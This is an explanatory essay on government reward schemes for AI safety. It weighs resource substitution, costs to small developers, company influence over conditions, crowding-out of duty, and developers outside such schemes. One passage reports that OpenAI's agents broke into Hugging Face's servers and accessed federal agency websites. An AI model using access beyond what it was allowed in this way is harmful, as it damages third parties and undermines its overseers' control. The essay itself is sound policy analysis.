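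When a company weakens a safety commitment, its staff and outsiders have less to hold it to. An employee who objected to a risky training run at Anthropic in 2025 could point to the company's commitment to pause, but the same employee now has to argue from weaker wording. The new policy also requires public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, which critics can use.

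Companies should be able to revise their safety frameworks, because the first ones described dangers that nobody had yet seen. A company may find that a required test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, or that a safeguard blocks useful medical research without stopping criminals. A company that could never revise its framework would also have a reason to promise as little as possible at the start.

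A reward scheme could allow revisions without letting companies keep credit for promises they have dropped. It could require several months' notice, an explanation of what the company had learned, and an outside opinion on whether the new commitment was at least as protective. It could also spread the payment over time. A company awarded $35 million in five equal yearly instalments that abandoned its commitment after two years would then receive only $14 million.

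## What harm can a scheme do when companies comply honestly?

Arbel's claim that rewards have little downside may not hold even if no company cheats, every auditor is accurate, and every company that accepts a reward does what it promised. A reward can affect many things that its conditions do not cover. In some models, it can make a race more dangerous. A reward can also do harm without changing how companies race.

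### What a company does with the savings

A reward that supports safety work can free a company's own resources for making AI more capable. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 for safety and 9,000 for capability research. A government lends it 500 more, on condition that it uses them only for safety. The company complies, but moves 500 of its own chips from safety to capability research.

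| | Own chips on safety | Government chips on safety | Chips on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Loan of 500 | 500 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Loan of 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Loan of 500, own safety effort protected | 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 |

Suppose a company already uses 1,000 chips for safety work. If a scheme lends it 500 more for that work and the company moves 500 of its own chips to other projects, the loan adds nothing to safety. A loan of 1,500 chips would add at least 500, because the company has only 1,000 of its own to move. A loan of a given size therefore adds most at companies that do little safety work.

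Companies might not move all the resources they could. Economists who study grants to local governments have often found that more of the money stays where the donor put it than simple theory predicts, a pattern called the flypaper effect. A safety team with a protected budget might benefit from the same inertia. But a company that reviews its compute budgets every quarter, as OpenAI did, has frequent chances to move chips elsewhere.

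Arbel's point that leading developers already have plenty of money is convincing for small sums but less so for large ones. A $35 million tax credit would pay for about 3,100 H100 chips for a year, or 0.2% of the compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI has. If a developer raised its prices enough to keep all of a $2 billion customer credit, it could pay for about 178,000 chips for a year, or 10% of that compute. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, subsidies, audits and fines all raise companies' spending on safety, but subsidies also raise their profits, while audits and fines reduce them.

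A government could require the company to maintain its own safety effort, as in the last row of the table. An auditor would then have to track all the company's safety work instead of just the government's chips. The rule would also give the company a reason to keep its safety effort low until the government records the starting level.

### Companies too small to qualify

Meeting a safety condition usually costs a large company less, relative to its size, than a small one. David Sacks accused Anthropic's November plan of regulatory capture on this basis. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

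*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that testing might cost a leading developer $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a major model. The essay argues from this that safety rules are affordable, but $25 million would be a tenth of a start-up's $250 million training budget.

A reward can have a similar effect to the mandate Sacks criticised. Suppose the tests cost every developer $25 million and the reward is worth 1% of what a company spends on training. A company that spends $25 billion receives $250 million, so it gains $225 million by joining. The start-up would receive only $2.5 million, so it declines. It loses nothing directly, but it now has to compete with a richer rival.

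Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already answered the same charge in August, saying that the company tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models.

Such exemptions can solve the problem for a mandate, but not for a reward. A start-up exempt from the tests would either receive the reward for doing nothing or go without it. A funder could instead pay for small developers' tests. At $25 million per developer, testing 20 developers would cost $500 million, although simpler models should be cheaper to test. The extra tests would also take up the time of evaluators, who are already scarce.

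The funder would still have to decide which developers were small. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* describes a dispute over a proposed limit of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the total associated with the leading models. Sacks argued that such a low limit would burden developers of much weaker systems. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and alter.

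### Who writes the conditions?

Large companies also have more influence over a scheme's requirements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a different oversight body in the summer. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to leading models and markets to encourage compliance. That access is a conditional reward, and the leading developers would supply part of it, so they would have an unusually strong claim to influence the conditions.

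The companies have a commercial interest in warning of danger. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American developers are doing so just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. Karpf adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

The proposals give mixed evidence about motive. In October, Anthropic took a draft bill to federal lawmakers. According to Politico's account, quoted in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke, and the bar is high, although the wording resembles California's existing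 laws. The November plan would be harder on Anthropic. It includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one, which would set back the companies with the best models most.

A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the first tax credit plan, argues that developers should advise on safety standards but not set them alone. An independent body could write the conditions for a reward, but it would know less about the newest models and need more time. It would also have to weigh complaints that the conditions burden small developers. LawAI, a research institute, observes that such complaints are often partly right but can easily become objections to any rule.

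### When payment replaces duty

Payment can also weaken people's sense that they ought to do something anyway. In the best-known study of this effect, published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, parents kept arriving late just as often.

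Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had come to see the fine as a low price for extra childcare, whereas before they had seen lateness as imposing on a teacher. The two economists also found a similar effect with rewards. Students who collected donations for charity raised less when they earned a small commission than when they earned nothing.

In 2006 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered an explanation based on reputation. People do good partly so that others will think well of them, but once there is a reward, observers cannot tell generosity from greed. In a simple version of the theory, the weight that observers give to a good deed as a sign of generosity is

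1 ÷ (1 + *ky*²).

Here *y* is the size of the reward, and *k* measures how much people differ in their love of money compared with how much they differ in generosity. With no reward, the weight is 1. If *k* is 1, a reward of 1 reduces the weight to a half and a reward of 2 to a fifth. The lost admiration can matter more to people than the payment, so they do less good than they would without the reward.

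This effect is probably weaker for companies. Observers already assume that every company wants money, so *k* should be small. If *k* is 0.1, a reward of 2 reduces the weight only to 71%. A company also cannot feel guilty, as a parent might about picking up a child late. Drug companies ran more trials after the tax credit for rare diseases, as they would if they simply wanted the money.

A company's employees can have a sense of duty, though, and much of the pressure for caution at AI companies comes from them. A researcher who asks for more chips to study deception now has to argue that the work matters. Under a generous tax credit, the researcher could more easily argue that the work pays for itself. If managers got used to that argument, they might be harder to persuade after the credit expired, much as the parents in Haifa did not return to their old habits.

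Arbel expects rewards to strengthen such researchers instead, and thinks the effects of prestige tend to last, unlike those of tax credits. Neither view is based on a study of AI companies. A funder could reduce the risk by paying only for work beyond a basic standard, which companies would have a duty to meet without payment. The least careful companies would then have to pay for the most improvement before they earned anything, so fewer of them would join.

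### Doing the companies' work for them

Grants to outside researchers can lead companies to do less safety work, even though the companies don't receive the money. Suppose a filter against dangerous requests would cost a company $5 million to develop and save it $8 million in lost business. The company would build the filter without any help. If a charity develops and publishes the same filter, the company uses the charity's version and keeps the $5 million, but its models end up with the same filter they would have had anyway. The charity's work makes a difference only if companies that would not have paid $5 million for the filter also adopt it.

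Similar reasoning applies to public alarm. When AI systems cause visible accidents, companies invest more in safety and governments come under pressure to act. Better safeguards prevent some of those accidents, so the alarm fades and both companies and governments do less. On this view, safety settles at the level that commercial interest and public alarm will support, and outside money mostly replaces effort that would have come anyway. If each dollar of outside funding eventually leads others to cut their own safety spending by 60 cents, a $10 million grant adds only $4 million of safety work, and if they cut a full dollar, it adds nothing.

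Events in 2026 partly support this account. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Kahn. It kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer while it introduced closer monitoring and stricter test environments. But OpenAI also acted because it had judged that an unreleased model posed a critical hacking risk.

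Governments responded less reliably. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord followed two weeks of further alarming news, including OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had accessed websites of two federal agencies. The alarm produced only a voluntary promise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Funders therefore should not assume that an accident they prevent would otherwise have led to a good law. They have more reason to worry that a government will offer a reward scheme instead of passing such a law.

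The argument also no longer holds once an AI system is capable enough that its first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because nobody could learn from the accident. Nobody knows exactly when that will be. Even an accident that serves as a useful warning can harm people who had no say in the matter.

The argument applies least to research that commercial incentives would not lead companies to do and that would not prevent today's accidents, such as methods for aligning far more capable systems or for checking compliance with a treaty. Funders could favour this research, but it takes longer to produce results and is harder to judge. When they reward ordinary safety work, they could require companies to report serious incidents publicly, so that having fewer accidents would not leave people with less information about the danger. But a company that reported honestly might then look more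 dangerous than a rival that had declined the reward, so some companies would decline it.

### Developers outside the scheme

Some developers would decline any reward that a Western government could plausibly offer. Many of the most capable downloadable models come from Chinese companies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading downloadable models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Users can often remove the safeguards from models they download.

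A scheme could make this problem worse if its conditions made participating companies slower or more expensive, because customers might then move to developers outside it. Some customers are already dividing their work between suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese models, which are far cheaper. A reward reduces this danger compared with a mandate because it covers some of the expense of being careful, but it would also have to make up for delays. A condition that delayed a company's release by six months could eliminate most or all of the lead that Hedlin describes.

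Arbel's customer credit could reach some foreign developers, but someone who downloads a free model and runs it on their own computer pays the developer nothing, so there is no price for the credit to reduce. The credit might also be too small to change which service a business buys. If a certified service costs $10 and an uncertified Chinese one costs $2, a 10% credit lowers the price of the certified service only to $9.

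Some developers outside the scheme will take safety seriously. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. A different reward might attract other developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, a form of legal protection, for developers of downloadable models. This could appeal to an American company that gives its models away and has little use for a discount on subscriptions. But people harmed by a protected model might find it harder to win compensation, and a Chinese company with few assets in the United States would have little reason to want the protection.

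Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would close more of the gap by requiring both downloadable and closed models to pass safety tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government could enforce a ban on failing models through the websites that distribute them and the cloud companies that run them.

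This plan would be a mandate, because every developer would have to meet its condition to sell or distribute models, so it would give up the political advantage that led Arbel to propose rewards. Businesses would lose some of their cheapest models, at least until evaluators had tested them. American law would also have little effect on data centres and users abroad, or on copies people had already downloaded.
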